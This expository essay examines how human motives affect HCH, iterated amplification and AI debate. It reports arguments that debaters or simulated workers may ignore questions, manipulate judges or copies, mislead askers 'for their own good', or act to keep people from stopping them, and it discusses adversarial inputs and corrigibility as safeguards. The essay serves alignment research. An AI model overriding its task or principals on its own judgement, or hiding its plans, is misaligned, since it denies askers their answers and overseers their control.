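# Human motives in ideal HCH and in learned imitations of human workers

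## HCH, amplification and imitation

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering hard questions. A person who receives a question can ask exact copies of themselves about parts of it, and each copy can consult further copies. AI safety researchers use HCH as an ideal because it precisely defines what one person would conclude with almost unlimited help from people who think the same way. Nobody can run HCH, but engineers can train a model to reproduce recorded human answers, and some proposals for building safe AI use such models in place of the people in HCH.

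Ideal HCH and models trained to imitate human workers are both based on people, who have their own motives. A person in the procedure may answer the question, decide that something else matters more, or cut corners because it is late. A model trained on that person's answers might reproduce these departures from the task, lose some, or show others that the person never made.

### Hugh and his machine

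Paul Christiano (2018) introduced HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, through an imaginary man, Hugh, who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had many problems.

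Suppose Hugh wants to know whether to repair his old car or buy a used one. A tree with three levels might look like this:

```
Hugh: Should I repair my old car or buy a used one?
 |
 +-- Copy 1: What will the old car cost me over three years?
 |     +-- Copy 1a: What will the new clutch cost?
 |     +-- Copy 1b: Which part of this model usually fails next?
 |
 +-- Copy 2: What will a used car cost me over three years?
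       +-- Copy 2a: What do sound used cars sell for nearby?
       +-- Copy 2b: How much would the insurance change?
```

The four copies at the bottom answer from what they know or can look up. Copies 1 and 2 each combine two replies into an estimate, and Hugh compares the estimates and decides. Every copy has Hugh's memory, character and preferences but sees only his own question, so copy 1b may not know that a purchase depends on his answer.

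Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's text, described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy has to think. In his description, the clock stops for anyone waiting for a reply, so the copies below them use none of their thinking time. This is one reason HCH remains an ideal. Adam Shimi points out in *Epistemology of HCH* that, because HCH is an ideal, there are no real examples of enlightened judgement to check the definition against. Researchers can only ask whether it fits their intuitions about good judgement and whether it helps them design a system.

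### Weak and strong HCH

In Christiano's original description, the copies exchange only questions and answers. Shimi notes that researchers now call this version weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies can also send one another messages and share a memory. People use "HCH" alone for either version.

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among many workers, described some of the mechanisms in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. One is the pointer, a label for a piece of data. A worker can pass a pointer on without reading the data. A worker with fifteen minutes cannot read a list of a million items, but can help to sort one by handing pointers to others. Ought also uses pointers to refer to workers. Hugh has a pointer to copy 1a, sends him a message, and gets back a reply and a new pointer to copy 1a as he is after the exchange. Hugh can then use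 the new pointer to ask him whether the price of the clutch included labour.

These additions increase what the copies can achieve. Copies of a person who knows no calculus would struggle to design a rocket through isolated questions and answers, but many copies with a common memory could work out the mathematics first. Replying to a commenter, Christiano considered a tree of ten levels in which every copy works for one day and asks ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies, which together do about three million years of work. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies had pointers, though he said most people were less optimistic.

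The additions also give a copy with his own aims more ways to pursue them. In weak HCH he can affect the final result only through the answer he returns, but in strong HCH he can also write to other copies and leave things in the shared memory.

### When the questions never end

Write H(Q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

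M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

Mathematicians call such an M a fixed point. If every chain of sub-questions ends, after finitely many steps, in a question Hugh answers unaided, there is only one fixed point, because the answers at each level determine the answers at the level above. But suppose Hugh always passes his question to the machine unchanged and repeats the reply. Then the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which any M satisfies.

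The commenter cousin_it raised a stranger possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy receives it from the copy below, every copy passes it up, and the equation holds. Christiano agreed that HCH has many solutions when the chain of questions never ends. If one of them is bad, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out and should not count on a method to find the right one by itself. The case is odd in terms of motives because no copy of Hugh ever wanted to give the universal answer or came up with it.

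Hugh can avoid the trouble by following a suggestion from another commenter, Vaniver. He would answer whatever he can, split only what is too complicated, and pass along a record of the splitting so far, so that a copy can notice when the questions run in a circle. A copy who gets nowhere can report that. Ought's stricter remedy is to give each question a budget, which is a maximum number of further consultations. The worker gives part of the budget to each sub-question and gets back what the helpers did not use. A finite budget forces the tree to end, and HCH is the limiting case in which the budget has no bound.

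### Versions that someone could build

Christiano also defined variants of HCH that don't require exact copies. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ". For a reinforcement learner A, which learns by trial and reward, max-HCHᴬ is the output A produces when it maximises the evaluation given by a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.

HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, though the two are easy to confuse. To predict HCH, P would have to predict directly what Hugh would say about his car at the top of a full tree of exact copies. In HCHᴾ, P only has to predict what Hugh would say after reading P's own answers to his sub-questions. If P gets the price of the clutch wrong, the Hugh whom P is predicting has read the wrong price, so even a perfect prediction of what he would say may be a bad answer about the car. Christiano therefore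 expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but to be easier to implement.

Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of his text, explains why in the case of the reinforcement learner. An algorithm that maximised the score assigned by HCH itself would probably choose better actions than max-HCHᴬ, but nobody can supply scores from HCH, so ordinary methods can't train it. The same reasoning applies to prediction, since no record of HCH's answers exists, but anyone can record what a person says after consulting a model.

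Human motives affect the two buildable versions in different ways. P reproduces what a person would say, so the person's aims affect it through their answers. A produces what a person would rate highly, which may be something the person would never have written.

Neither version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match that algorithm but that HCHᴾ probably could not. He was also unsure whether either would keep reflecting the human's judgement. A more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable.

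### The training loop

The practical route towards HCH is iterated amplification, which alternates two steps. In amplification, a person H answers a question with the help of many copies of the current model, A[n]. In distillation, engineers train a single faster model to reproduce what that whole team does. In symbols:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

At the start the model is useless and H works almost alone. The next model learns H's simple answers, H uses that model to answer slightly harder questions, and training continues on the results. Chi Nguyen writes in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) that a round is worthwhile only if amplification adds more to the system's ability than distillation loses. Engineers accept the loss because the tree grows exponentially and would be impractical to run without distillation.

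Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a working version, in which X is the model and a second model, H′, learns to predict H. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question and final answer.
2. H′ learns to predict H's decisions from those records.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with X, answers many more questions.
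4. X learns from the answers that H′ and X produced together.

X therefore learns from H only indirectly, through another model's imitation of H. The table shows who does the work in each system. A "simulated human" is an exact copy who would think and want the same things as the original.

| System | Real human | Simulated human | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Hugh, at the top | Every copy below him | None |
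| HCHᴾ | Only as the source of P's training records | None | P, which gives every answer |
| Amplify(H, A[n]) | H, who splits the question and combines the replies | None | Copies of A[n], which answer the parts |
| A[n+1] | None | None | A[n+1], which answers alone |
| Amplify(H′, X) | Only as the source of the records for H′ | None | H′ in H's role, X as the helpers |

The trained model need not work internally like a tree of people. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own way of reaching the answers, without splitting questions into parts. One reading of the proposal places a helpful trained assistant, rather than a person, at each node of the tree from the start. Hubinger (2020) states in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that training a model to imitate a human who consults that same model leads to HCH only in the limit of infinite data, an infinitely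 large model and infinite training time, so any real system will fall short of the ideal.

Christiano and colleagues also argue that copies of X are easier to coordinate than a human team, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem in front of it and nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. Their experiments cannot show whether this is right, because a hand-coded algorithm with no preferences to pass on played the part of H. It was called between 6,000 and 24,000 times for each of five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. When a person plays H, training X to solve the problem means training it to give the answer that H gave, or that H′ predicts H would give. In the paper's example, H compares two designs for a city's transit system and must decide how to weigh cost, risk and the needs of different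 passengers. The hope is that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill, but it could also learn H's self-interested preferences, such as favouring the design with a stop near H's house.

### Motive and ability

Hubinger allows that the humans in HCH might follow a bad policy either by accident or on purpose. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) distinguishes the two. He calls an assistant aligned with H when it is trying to do what H wants, which describes its motives, not its knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant fails because it lacks knowledge, and telling it about the oranges would fix the problem. If it instead knew that H wanted oranges but bought apples because the seller paid a commission, the problem would be its motives, and telling it what H wants would not help.

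The line is harder to draw with a trained model. Christiano thought it unclear how to apply words such as "motive" and "incentive" to an AI system, and warned against reading a system's incentives off its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not out to maximise it. It is safer to start with the model's outputs and define a deviation as an output that serves some aim other than the assigned task, whether that aim is selfish, moral or mere convenience. The aim may be someone else's. For example, a model may reproduce a shortcut that is in the records because a tired worker wanted rest, even though the model itself gets no rest from it.

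### Copy, dampen, amplify, invent

Suppose a worker processes expense claims. For each claim, he should open the receipt, compare the totals and write "receipt checked". In one claim out of ten, he writes the words without opening the receipt. Engineers then train a model on a full log of his actions and use it to process similar claims.

Suppose a worker skips the receipt in one claim out of ten. A model that imitates the worker copies this deviation if it skips the receipt equally often, dampens it if it skips one in fifty or none, and amplifies it if it skips one in three. If the model makes up receipt numbers, which the worker never did, it invents a deviation.

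The outcome can depend on how the model chooses its actions. Suppose nothing in the log shows which receipts the worker will skip, so the model learns only that he opens nine in ten. If it picks actions at random with those odds, it will also skip about one in ten, but if it always takes the most likely action, it will open every receipt and the worker's deviation will disappear. If he had skipped six in ten, always taking the most likely action would have led the model to skip them all.

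Three of the four verbs depend on a known human rate for comparable work. An off-distribution query, meaning a question unlike any in the records, may have no such rate, and counting skipped receipts in the old log will not provide one.

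## Exact simulation: the person who decides not to answer

Ideal HCH uses exact copies of Hugh instead of a trained model, so nothing can dampen or amplify his deviations. Each copy answers, refuses or changes the subject exactly when Hugh would in the same position. The result therefore depends on whether a capable, well-meaning person with almost unlimited help would answer the question at all. Joe Collman, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that such a person often would not. His argument concerns debate, another method of getting answers from AI systems, where he thought the point was clearest.

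### Alice says 4

In debate, two AI systems answer the same question and argue for their answers in short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and engineers train the systems to win. Proponents hope that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise which answer has the better case.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice, one of the AI debaters, says 4. Bob, the other, describes something people could do immediately to make human extinction less likely, and argues convincingly that picking this reply would be best for the world by the judge's own values. The instructions tell the judge to select the response that best answers the question. Collman expects the judge to pick Bob anyway. His argument has five premises:

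1. The judge cares about consequences and will break a rule if enough good comes of it.
2. Very capable debaters know things that are worth far more than the answer to an ordinary question.
3. The most valuable of these things usually has nothing to do with the question.
4. Replies have a maximum length, so words spent on the question leave less room for anything else.
5. The verdict affects later replies, because training makes the debaters more likely to repeat whatever won.

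If so, the most valuable reply of a given length will be much the same whatever the question was. Bob could start with "4" because it takes almost no space, but a direct answer to a harder question would take up space that he could fill with something more important.

This can happen without anyone deceiving the judge. He can believe that 4 is the better answer to the question and still decide that Bob should win. Collman points out that "Your house is on fire" is not a malign reply to "What is 2 + 2?" if the house is on fire.

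Collman was more than 99% confident that the problem exists for debaters who play perfectly. He was about 70% confident that he had not overlooked a trivial fix and that nobody could safely ignore the problem in practice. He expected it to appear soon after a system becomes better than its users at choosing which question to ask next. The debaters' replies would probably change gradually, first clarifying or extending the question, then adding other information, and finally ignoring the question altogether. Collman ran no experiment and asked readers how to test the argument without assuming its conclusion.

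Engineers train the system on a particular subject by asking about it, which stops working if the debaters ignore the question and offer extremely valuable information on something else. Asking only harmless questions also stops being a safeguard, because a debater who can win by talking about anything can choose the subject on which the judge is easiest to fool, such as a radical plan to save the world.

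### Reasons to pick Alice

The judge reads both replies, so he could mark 4 as correct and follow Bob's advice anyway. When commenters raised this, Collman answered that the judge would still care about the training signal, the effect of his verdict on what the debaters do later. He imagined a judge in a burning building who has to decide when to have lunch. One debater warns of the fire and other unnoticed dangers, while the other suggests one o'clock. The judge can escape whichever debater wins, but he also wants to hear about the next danger, so he rewards the warning.

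Engineers could discard every reply that a human has judged and show users only replies chosen by an AI that predicts human verdicts. The judge's choice would then have no effect through the reply itself, but Bob would still win because the judge would want to encourage replies like his. That reason disappears after training. If the debaters have no other convincing argument for ignoring the question, Collman expects them to go back to answering it once they know that training has stopped.

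The judge could also follow the rules today and ask for Bob's information next week. Collman replied that delay is harmful. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two more stars permanently out of reach every second. He guessed that each second of delay in reducing the risk of extinction loses ten million stars in expectation. These figures will persuade only a judge who gives weight to people who might one day live around distant stars, and many thoughtful people don't. Collman's better reply is that anyone who relies on the judge to wait must be confident that no persuasive argument for haste exists. Finding fault with his argument about stars does not justify that confidence, especially when a very capable debater is looking for another argument.

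A cautious judge may think that breaking the rules would spoil the training, and that a reliable question-answerer is worth more than one piece of good advice. Collman found this plausible when the advice is only somewhat more valuable than the answer. But Bob could agree with the judge and, instead of answering the question, suggest a way to make the training safer. He could also argue that the system needs practice in answering important questions directly, and that the question about 2 + 2 is unimportant.

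Collman uses the name "Kant 2.0" for a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, after the philosopher who held that some duties have no exceptions. He doubts that anyone would stay so strict against a very persuasive debater. He also doubts that anyone should want the values of a person who would choose the answer "one o'clock" while the building burns to have much influence. Such a judge might reward a correct answer that is dangerous to publish. Restricting replies to yes or no would largely solve the problem in practice, but it would also rule out most of the questions people want such a system to answer.

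One commenter thought the argument defeats itself. If rewarding Bob is good, there is no problem, and if it is bad, a rational judge will see that and pick Alice. Collman answered that judges are not fully rational, and that an outsider who sees a judge choose a non-answer can't easily tell whether the judge had a good reason or a debater manipulated him. His conclusion is then that ignoring the question makes manipulation harder to notice, even when ignoring it is right. This is more modest and, I think, more convincing.

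### From the judge to Hugh

Collman thought that similar problems of human motivation matter for HCH, but he called the case "less clear-cut". The main difference is that nobody trains an exact copy. Hugh can't improve later answers by rewarding a good one, so the reason that persuaded the judge in the burning building doesn't apply. In weak HCH, Hugh has only the answer itself to work with.

But that answer matters more than a judge's verdict, because the judge can reject Bob and still use his advice, while whatever Hugh leaves out of his answer never reaches the person who asked. Waiting is also harder, because the copies start the next question with Hugh's original memories, and whatever earlier copies discovered is lost unless somebody wrote it in the answer. The person asking may never think to request it.

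For Hugh to abandon a question in exact HCH, all of these conditions have to hold:

- He cares about what happens in the world, beyond doing the task well.
- He believes that somebody will read his answer and that it will have effects.
- He knows something more valuable than the answer, and he can't fit both into his reply.
- His instructions, promises and sense of his role don't hold him to the task.

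When Hugh asks about his own car, the copies are unlikely to know anything more valuable than the answer. They start with his memories, so they can tell him nothing new except what the tree has worked out since. Copy 1b, who is finding out which part of the car usually fails next, will probably not come across a way to prevent a war. A more valuable discovery is likelier in a tree that does three million years of work, or when a stranger asks the question and Hugh knows something the stranger does not. Hugh can also ask a copy what would be most useful to tell the person outside. If the clock stops while he waits, this takes him almost no time or effort.

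Even then, Hugh may have room to cover the car and end with a warning. The warning would be a deviation, but the person who asked would still get the answer. Hugh has to choose only if the length limit is tight or if he believes the answer itself would do harm.

A copy lower in the tree also has to convince the copies above him, who share his concerns but have not seen his reasons. Collman noticed a similar problem in forms of debate where a judge sees only one step of a long argument. If the rules tell the judge to do X and one of the conclusions in front of him is "Don't do X", he will probably do X unless he can also see a good argument against it. Similarly, if copy 1 asks about spare parts and gets back "Forget the car", he may well ignore it. He would pay more attention if the reply had room for an explanation.

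Most people probably follow instructions most of the time. Interpreters translate speeches they disagree with, and exam candidates answer the questions on the paper even when they can think of better ones. But an interpreter who smelled smoke would stop translating. Collman's argument is about cases like this, and he notes that people can't bind themselves just by saying they will follow the rules.

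### A sovereign that may choose to answer

Researchers call an AI system an "oracle" if it only answers questions, and a "sovereign" if it pursues aims in the world on its own judgement. Collman says that HCH "is best considered a sovereign, not an oracle", and that it is an oracle only if it wants to be. In exact HCH, that choice is Hugh's, because the machine returns whatever he would write, and he can write anything.

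In Collman's deliberately contrived example, Hugh knows that writing "42" will save the world and that writing anything else will doom it. When asked "What is the capital of France?", Hugh writes "42", and so does a perfect simulation of him. The simulation fails at the task because it has Hugh's values. If a filter blocked every reply except city names, Hugh would look for another way to convey the message.

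Collman's more realistic example is a badly chosen question. Suppose an accurate answer would do some good, but answering the best question Hugh's copies can think of would do a thousand times more. Hugh could try to answer both, but Collman thinks the original question might come after 100,000 more important ones. The people outside could respond by asking for the most useful information available. Hugh and his copies would then be choosing the questions as well as the answers, and Collman suggests that if anything in this arrangement is a tool, it is the people outside.

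He also warns against predicting Hugh's behaviour in HCH from his behaviour at home. The copies have his values but far more resources, and a person with a trillion dollars may do things they would never do on a salary. Hugh may never have misled anyone for their own good because he was never sure enough that he was right, but he might be sure enough after the equivalent of a million years of study.

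The word "sovereign" suggests more power than the machine necessarily has. Hugh only writes an answer, and the person who receives it can ignore it. He has much more influence over an organisation that follows his advice than over someone who just wants to know the capital of France.

### What the copies have in common

Collman is optimistic because the copies share all their non-selfish values, so as far as they are trying to change the world, they are trying to change it in the same way. If Hugh wants fewer children to die of malaria, every copy wants that too, and one child saved counts the same for all of them. Collman adds that Hugh's values may conflict, though careful selection of the person might avoid this. If Hugh cares about both farmers and farm animals, one copy could give more weight to the farmers in its answer and another to the animals, depending on what each had just read.

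Selfish wants work differently because they are about whoever has them. In an example from the discussion under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, someone is about to be copied, and afterwards one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two for the other. Before the copying, a selfish person would prefer his future copy to choose the two units. But once the copies exist, the one who chooses will take the single unit, because the other copy's pleasure is no longer his. The copies want different things even though they have the same character and memories.

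Another commenter compared this to a memory address, the number a computer uses to locate data. The same address leads to different data on another computer. Similarly, the "I" in "I want to go on living" refers to a different person for each copy.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, was trying to explain how people become selfish, since nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. One possible explanation he gave is that a person begins by caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made it too. On that account, copies 1a and 1b would stop caring about each other as soon as they read different questions.

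Suppose each copy expects to stop existing when he returns his answer, and would rather continue. If copy 1 can keep only one of copies 1a and 1b at work, they are rivals, because each wants to be the one who continues. Each might leave his answer unfinished and hint that he needs another day. They would probably do the same thing, because they have the same character and are in the same situation. This would be a shared deviation even though they have no shared goal.

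Many ordinary selfish motives don't apply to copies in the tree. Copy 2 remembers enjoying comfortable cars, but he will never drive the car that Hugh buys, so he has no selfish reason to favour one with better seats or to work hard on the question. He may still care about the other Hugh, as people care about a brother.

### Well-meaning people in bureaucracies

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expected HCH to fail in basically the same ways as real bureaucracies, and for the same reasons. In a discussion under Wentworth's research agenda, *The Plan*, Collman objected that much of the infighting and miscommunication in a growing organisation happens because people have different values, assumptions and incentives. Copies of one person share values, so they would have less of this trouble, and in strong HCH they could organise themselves however they liked.

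Wentworth replied that most people in real bureaucracies already mean well. Having worked in organisations as they grew, he thought the main difficulty was information. Few problems divide neatly into parts, and people are bad at finding new ways to divide them. Managers can't write instructions that cover every situation. Someone who knows little about a subject struggles to tell which of two answers is better. His example was government intelligence agencies, which exist to support a decision-maker at the top, much as the copies support Hugh. As far as he knew, they were no less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

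The car example shows how this could happen in HCH. Copy 1 asks what a new clutch costs, and copy 1a gives the price of the part without the labour. Hugh then repairs a car he should have sold, although everybody was trying to help him.

Collman agreed with most of this but thought it made HCH inefficient rather than untrustworthy. The copies could spend more than 99% of their effort on checking. Hugh could also pass the whole question to many teams of copies, who would try different approaches and criticise one another's work, as scientists do. If they still failed, a cautious Hugh could say so instead of giving a wrong answer.

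Wentworth answered that more workers do not solve every problem. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, he probably can't tell which of his copies can. And if he fails to convey what he wants, nobody below him can find out what he meant. Wentworth also objected to answering every difficulty by saying that the humans will deal with it. He wanted a full list in advance of what they would have to do. Collman replied that if anyone could write such a list, there would be little need for people in the system. He conceded that iterated amplification, which doesn't have the resources for such elaborate checking, is harder to defend.

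In a later discussion, Wentworth cited start-ups of about twenty people, where coordination was difficult even though hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit. These start-ups show that good intentions alone don't make coordination easy. Wei Dai pointed out that economic theories of why organisations waste effort mostly assume that their members have different interests, and argued that most of the waste in those theories disappears without that assumption. Nobody has observed an organisation like HCH, with identical people and free labour, so neither the start-ups nor the theories settle how one would behave.

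Wentworth's account also suggests how well-meaning copies could produce a deviation that none of them would endorse on reflection. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copy above passes it on. In a very large tree, there are many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top, whether or not they are true. Hugh doesn't face a skilled debater looking for arguments that would move him, as Collman's judge did, but this selection for persuasiveness could have a similar effect. Wentworth said he would be considerably more hopeful if the copies could run experiments.

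When Wentworth pictured a tree made of copies of himself, he thought that they would mostly refuse, politely, to take part, and that their output might be "lol nope". A person may abandon the task simply because he thinks the procedure is a bad one, even if he has no grand plan for the world.

### Questions that change the reader

So far, Hugh has kept the values he started with. David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, worried about "adversarial questions", which would change a copy's goals so much that he stops answering in good faith. The copy might then write misleading answers to influence the copies above him. Udell thought that the copies in a large tree could come across such questions by accident, because together they consider so many.

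Political and religious writing shows that text can convert people. Udell was not very worried about ideology, because the organisers can choose a level-headed person and warn him. He worried more about threats. In his example, a copy of the person uses a program that searches for mathematical proofs, and the program returns a valid proof that many simulations of the person will be tortured unless he acts in a certain way. Udell acknowledged that nobody has ever met a convincing argument of this kind. He also suspected that among all possible short texts, most of which are gibberish, some would change a reader's goals without giving him any reason to change them.

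He proposed several protections. The copies could follow a rulebook that forbids unrestricted computer searches and requires them to decline political questions. Short messages between copies would leave less room for manipulation. Udell reported Christiano's view that only messages of about six common words are certain to be safe. Other copies could read each worker's records and remove anyone who seemed to have changed sides, though this would roughly double the resources needed. Udell thought that these measures could make the problem manageable, but that the system would be slower and would refuse some questions. Wei Dai asked whether people would then have to do without the system's help on moral and social progress. Udell said they probably would, at least at first.

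Collman mainly responded that one form of the danger exists before anyone reads an adversarial question. Hugh's own values, unchanged, will lead his copies to mislead people or ignore their questions whenever they judge, with all that help, that this is right. The rulebook has the same weakness, since Hugh may at some point think that breaking it is justified. Collman was also less confident in short messages as a safeguard, because a first message only has to make the reader ask a question whose answer moves him a little closer to being converted.

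Another commenter doubted that strange strings of text were the main danger, since they are hard to find unless someone is searching for them. He worried more about patterns of thought that repair themselves, so that a copy who receives a slightly garbled version passes on a clearer one. The universal answer that brainwashes its readers would be a poor example, because a small error might break it. A more durable pattern would look like an exaggerated form of ordinary human nature, such as a grievance that each copy finds convincing and states a little more forcefully than the last. Udell said this had changed his mind significantly.

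Udell also replied to Collman that he wanted HCH to be a meek research assistant, which would work on whatever people asked, even a poorly chosen question, and help them build something better. It would not have to decide wisely which questions deserve an answer. Collman had no objection to such an assistant, but he had not seen an argument that imitating a person would produce one. People trust HCH because it does what Hugh would do, and a meek version would have to keep working in the cases where Hugh would stop. Unless Hugh is corrigible, the meek version's safety would need some other justification.

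## The assistant version: help the asker instead of following one's own aims

Defenders of iterated amplification respond to the problem with Hugh's values by replacing him with an assistant. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, first describes HCH as an endless tree of humans in boxes, then says each box should instead hold a corrigible assistant, something like a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia and has little time to reflect. Christiano had no major disagreements with Zhu's account. A human still trains the assistants and splits questions during amplification, but the tree no longer consists of people with their own lives and causes.

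In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano wants such an assistant to help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, and make better decisions. It should also keep him informed and leave him in control of his resources. It turns off when he presses the button because he wants it to.

An assistant needs to do more than share the asker's goals. Suppose Hugh helps a stranger, Rosa, only because her plans happen to serve a cause he cares about. If her plans change, he has a reason to obstruct her. Christiano warned that with this kind of helper, even a slight difference in values can create adversaries. A corrigible assistant with a slightly wrong idea of what Rosa wants still knows that she would want that idea corrected, so it tries to learn what she wants. Christiano therefore describes a broad "basin of attraction", in which an assistant that starts close enough to the right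 disposition tends to correct its remaining errors.

Imitating a person does not by itself make an AI try to help the asker. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano said that an AI would not be corrigible if it imitated a human "who was simply attempting to get what they want". The engineers would have to record the human while he was trying to help the asker.

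### Three ways to read a request

Suppose Rosa asks the tree whether to repair her car or buy a used one. The tree's response depends on the question each node asks itself.

1. **What is best?** If Hugh is in the node, he weighs whatever he cares about. He might shade the estimates so that Rosa gives up driving, because he worries about the climate.
2. **What is best according to Rosa's values?** The node first works out what Rosa wants and then looks for the action that scores highest on that description. If the description is "the cheapest transport for three years", the node might exaggerate the cost of repairs, because Rosa is fond of her old car and would otherwise keep it.
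3. **Given my best guess about Rosa's values, what should I do to help her?** The node gives her both estimates, tells her that it assumed price mattered most, and asks whether she would pay extra to keep the old car.

The second version looks harmless, and in *Universality and security amplification* Christiano used it to show how a group can go wrong through innocent steps. A node that optimises for a fixed description of Rosa has no reason to check the description with her, and may even have a reason to hide what it is doing, since she might change the description and spoil the plan. In the third version, her correction is useful information to the node.

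Christiano applied the same rule to making toast. When a node asks for the fastest way to make toast, it should also ask for that method's advantages and drawbacks, so that the drawbacks come up during planning. If a node reasons backwards from its goal and arrives at "make sure this person can't stop me", it should notice that the step is bad.

This rule is not easy for people to follow. Wei Dai had assumed that any description of Rosa's values would already include doubt about them, and he guessed that more than 80% of readers had misunderstood the example. Christiano replied that he did not know exactly what the overseer, the person who trains and supervises the system, should do to be corrigible. He thought a very wary person might manage it, but he was mainly counting on better theory. He also expected the tree to need more nodes to reach the same performance.

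### The engineer and the visitor

Wei Dai noticed that in the basin of attraction argument, the same person trains the AI, receives its help and supplies the preferences it tries to satisfy. In a December 2018 discussion, Christiano distinguished the overseer from the user. The overseer trains the system to reason corrigibly, which people have to do only because nobody can yet write down what corrigible reasoning is. The user is whoever the finished system helps.

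Christiano usually pictured the overseer as a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to google.com. The engineer trains a general question-answering system, and another part of the product queries it about how to be corrigible to the current visitor. The engineer supervised answers to this question during training, so how the system treats the visitor's interests depends on the engineer's idea of good service. Christiano conceded that the result would probably be imperfectly corrigible because of the "imperfect motives of Google engineers", much as with other technologies.

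Suppose the engineer gets a bonus when visitors stay longer on the site. He may rate a rambling answer above a short one, and the assistant may learn that rambling helps people. The assistant gets no bonus and is not trying to keep anyone on the site, but if asked what would help the visitor, it would give the answer it had learned to treat as helpful, which would be wrong. Changing the question in each node does not remove the influence of the engineer's motive, because his ratings taught the system what "help" means.

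Some limits on the assistant's help are deliberate. Wei Dai pointed out that it would refuse to give a visitor its source code or explain how to break into a bank, and that no visitor could switch it off. He thought "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" described it better than "corrigible". If the assigned task is to help visitors within those policies, these refusals are part of the task, but the rambling is still a deviation from it.

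Christiano proposed training flawed overseers and using them in ways that tolerate their remaining flaws, since he thought most flaws could not be removed. He also said he was less convinced than before that corrigibility was the right idea for reasoning about what happens between the nodes, though he still thought it was a good way to think about how the finished system behaves towards its user.

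### What a flawed teacher can teach

An assistant could plausibly be better than its teacher, because people want things from others that they don't do themselves. A selfish employer, for example, still wants honest staff. In Zhu's account, the assistant learns to choose actions that the overseer would rate highly, on a scale of one to five, if he had just seen them. Almost anyone would give a low rating to an assistant that manipulated him. The overseer also questions the assistant about its reasons, audits it thoroughly at random, and punishes it severely for subversive plans. Zhu uses imitation to get the assistant started, but relies mainly on this training by reward to keep it helpful.

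These ratings protect the person who gives them. The selfish employer wants staff who are honest with him, and may not mind if they mislead his customers. If Hugh gives the ratings and Rosa asks the questions, the ratings protect her only if he rewards answers that help her even when he gains nothing. So the method should be better at removing motives that work against Hugh than at removing motives Hugh has himself.

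A system that learns only by imitation lacks even this protection. Hugh has to behave like a good assistant throughout the recording, including when he is bored or disagrees with the person asking. Christiano hopes that a system will pick up corrigibility along with other useful habits if people supervise the steps of its reasoning. He granted that this learned disposition can fail when learning is unreliable, so it cannot be the protection against such failures. According to Zhu, Christiano accepted that it might not be possible to learn corrigibility safely, and he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if so.

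### Questions too small to do harm

Another approach is to give each worker so little to decide that motives hardly matter. Christiano expects copies of himself to cooperate honestly, apart from rare lapses. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The other copies can outvote one that lapses. If lapses are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies lapse on the same day is about three in a trillion. But an adversarial question of the kind Udell worried about would make all ten copies who read it deviate in the same way, so voting would not help. Christiano calls such an input an attack.

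His remedy is to split every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if he chose questions by some random, harmless method. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?" because it could also have come from a question about the Spanish flu, or from thousands of others. In his calculation, if a question has 16 parts, nobody who sees one part should be able to guess the original with more than one chance in 32. The hope is that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the simplest questions the tree needs. A group that works this way is harder to attack than one person, a group of such groups is harder still, and so on. Christiano was sure that this was not yet the right definition of complexity.

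He felt fairly safe assuming that a hundred million (10⁸) questions would contain no attack on a careful and well-briefed person, but he felt unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He thought that by looking for dangerous questions instead of writing at random, they could in effect test a hundred million.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, equates the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ with phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. He calls a worker who sees only phrases this short a low-bandwidth overseer. Engineers could replace this overseer with a table of recorded responses to every permitted input. A high-bandwidth overseer reads ordinary requests for between fifteen minutes and a day, and the main requirement is trying to be helpful.

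A table has no motives, so boredom or a change of loyalty can't affect its answers. It would still contain any self-serving answers Hugh gave while it was being filled in, but other people could look for them because the entries don't change.

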